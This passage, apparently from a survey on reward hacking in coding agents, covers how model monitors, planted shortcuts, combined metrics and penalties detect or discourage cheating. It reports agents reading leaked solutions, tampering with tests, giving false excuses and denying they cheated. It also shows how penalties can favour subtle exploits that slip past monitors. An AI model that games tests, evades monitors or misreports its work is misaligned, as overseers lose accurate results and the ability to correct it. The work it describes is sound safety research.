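Model judges detect cheating well in simple cases. On the unambiguous problems in EvilGenie, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and missed none of the known cases, and hidden tests added little to what the judges found. In ImpossibleBench, model monitors caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on short problems but only 42% to 65% on the SWE-bench tasks. Some agents gave plausible excuses that the monitors accepted. In one case, Claude Opus 4.1 made a change that contradicted its instructions and claimed it was necessary for compatibility with older software.

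Asking the agent whether it cheated is less reliable. AISI found that models did not consistently admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either. AISI therefore combines a model monitor with human review and treats the cheating rates it measures as lower bounds.

A judge's verdict may also depend on a cut-off. In *Incident-Arena* (2026), GPT-6 Astra gives each run a suspicion score between 0 and 1. A score of at least 0.3 counts as an attempt to cheat, and at least 0.85 as an exploit. The accuracy of the labels therefore depends on how well the judge ranks the runs and where the cut-offs fall in that ranking.

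*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) avoids this judgement by planting a copy of the solution or the tests where an agent might find it, so that software can detect whether the agent uses it. The method gives clear evidence about the planted shortcuts but none about others, and an agent trained against it might learn to avoid only the planted ones.

### Several metrics at once

An exploit that works on one metric may fail on another. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by the AI company Poolside, reports that a training run raised its model's score on SWE-bench Pro by 20% over a weekend, to about 64%. Staff suspected an exploit because other benchmarks showed no such jump. They found that the agent was reading the reference solutions in old project records left in the test environment. Comparing benchmarks might not have exposed the exploit if they had all shared this flaw.

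How developers combine the metrics also matters. In the compiler example, the average of the visible and hidden scores is 48.5% for the fake compiler and 48% for the genuine one, so the fake would still rank first. Multiplying the two scores gives the fake 0% and the genuine compiler about 23%. Taking the square root of each score before adding them would also put the genuine compiler first. Rescaling can therefore help once a second metric exposes the exploit.

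*Multi-step SWE* (2026) multiplies two pass/fail checks to score tasks that ask an agent to make software faster. The reward is 1 if the program passes the correctness checks and its speed-up exceeds a threshold, and 0 otherwise. A fast program with wrong outputs earns nothing, and an agent gains nothing by faking a speed-up far above the threshold. But an agent that can exploit both checks still gets the full reward. Once developers train on every metric they have, they also lose the independent comparison that alerted Poolside.

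### Penalties for detected cheating

Review can also change what an agent learns, if developers withhold the reward or subtract points when they detect cheating. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) reports the strongest measured effect, from training that filtered out faulty tasks and monitored the agent's actions. Across three versions of SWE-bench, the share of tasks the agent solved by cheating fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and the share it solved honestly rose from 40.22% to 60.53%.

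If the two shares add up to the total pass rate, that rate fell from 68.8% to 61.1%, so a developer who saw only the test results would have thought the agent got worse. The figures don't separate the effect of monitoring from that of the filter. They also depend on how well the team detected cheating, because any exploit it missed would count as an honest solution.

The Qwen Team also compared pass rates for runs with different suspicious actions. Runs in which the agent retrieved a solution passed 72% of the time, compared with 60% overall, but runs in which it tampered with the evaluation software passed only 41%. Agents may tamper more on hard tasks, so this doesn't show that tampering lowers the pass rate. GRPO and similar methods reinforce whatever passes, so without monitoring, training would reward successful retrieval just as it rewards honest work.

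A penalty can also favour exploits that are harder to detect. Suppose an honest success or an undetected exploit earns a reward of 1, a failure earns 0 and a detected exploit earns −1. On a task where honest work succeeds 10% of the time, it earns 0.1 on average. Suppose also that exploits always pass the tests. A crude exploit that the monitor catches 90% of the time then earns −0.8 on average, while a subtle one that it catches 20% of the time earns 0.6. Training would then favour the subtle exploit over honest work.

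Increasing the penalty to 10 would lower the subtle exploit's average to −1.2. But if the monitor also wrongly flagged 2% of honest runs, honest work would average about −0.1, and the agent would do better by not attempting the task. An exploit that the monitor never catches still earns 1, however large the penalty. Such an exploit has the same test score and monitoring result as an honest success, so no function of those two values can distinguish them.

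METR warned of this effect in 2025, citing experiments in which models under strong training pressure evaded a monitor instead of giving up cheating. It suggested that developers use the monitor to find flaws in the scoring software and fix them, without punishing the model. The Qwen Team argues that no fixed reward can remain effective as models improve, so developers must keep updating their checks.

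METR was somewhat reassured by how openly GPT-5.6 Sol cheated, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous behaviour. If a future model showed much less misconduct, METR could become more concerned, since the model might have learned to avoid detection. METR says that ruling this out would require deep access to a developer's internal systems, which evaluators do not get in an ordinary pre-release test.
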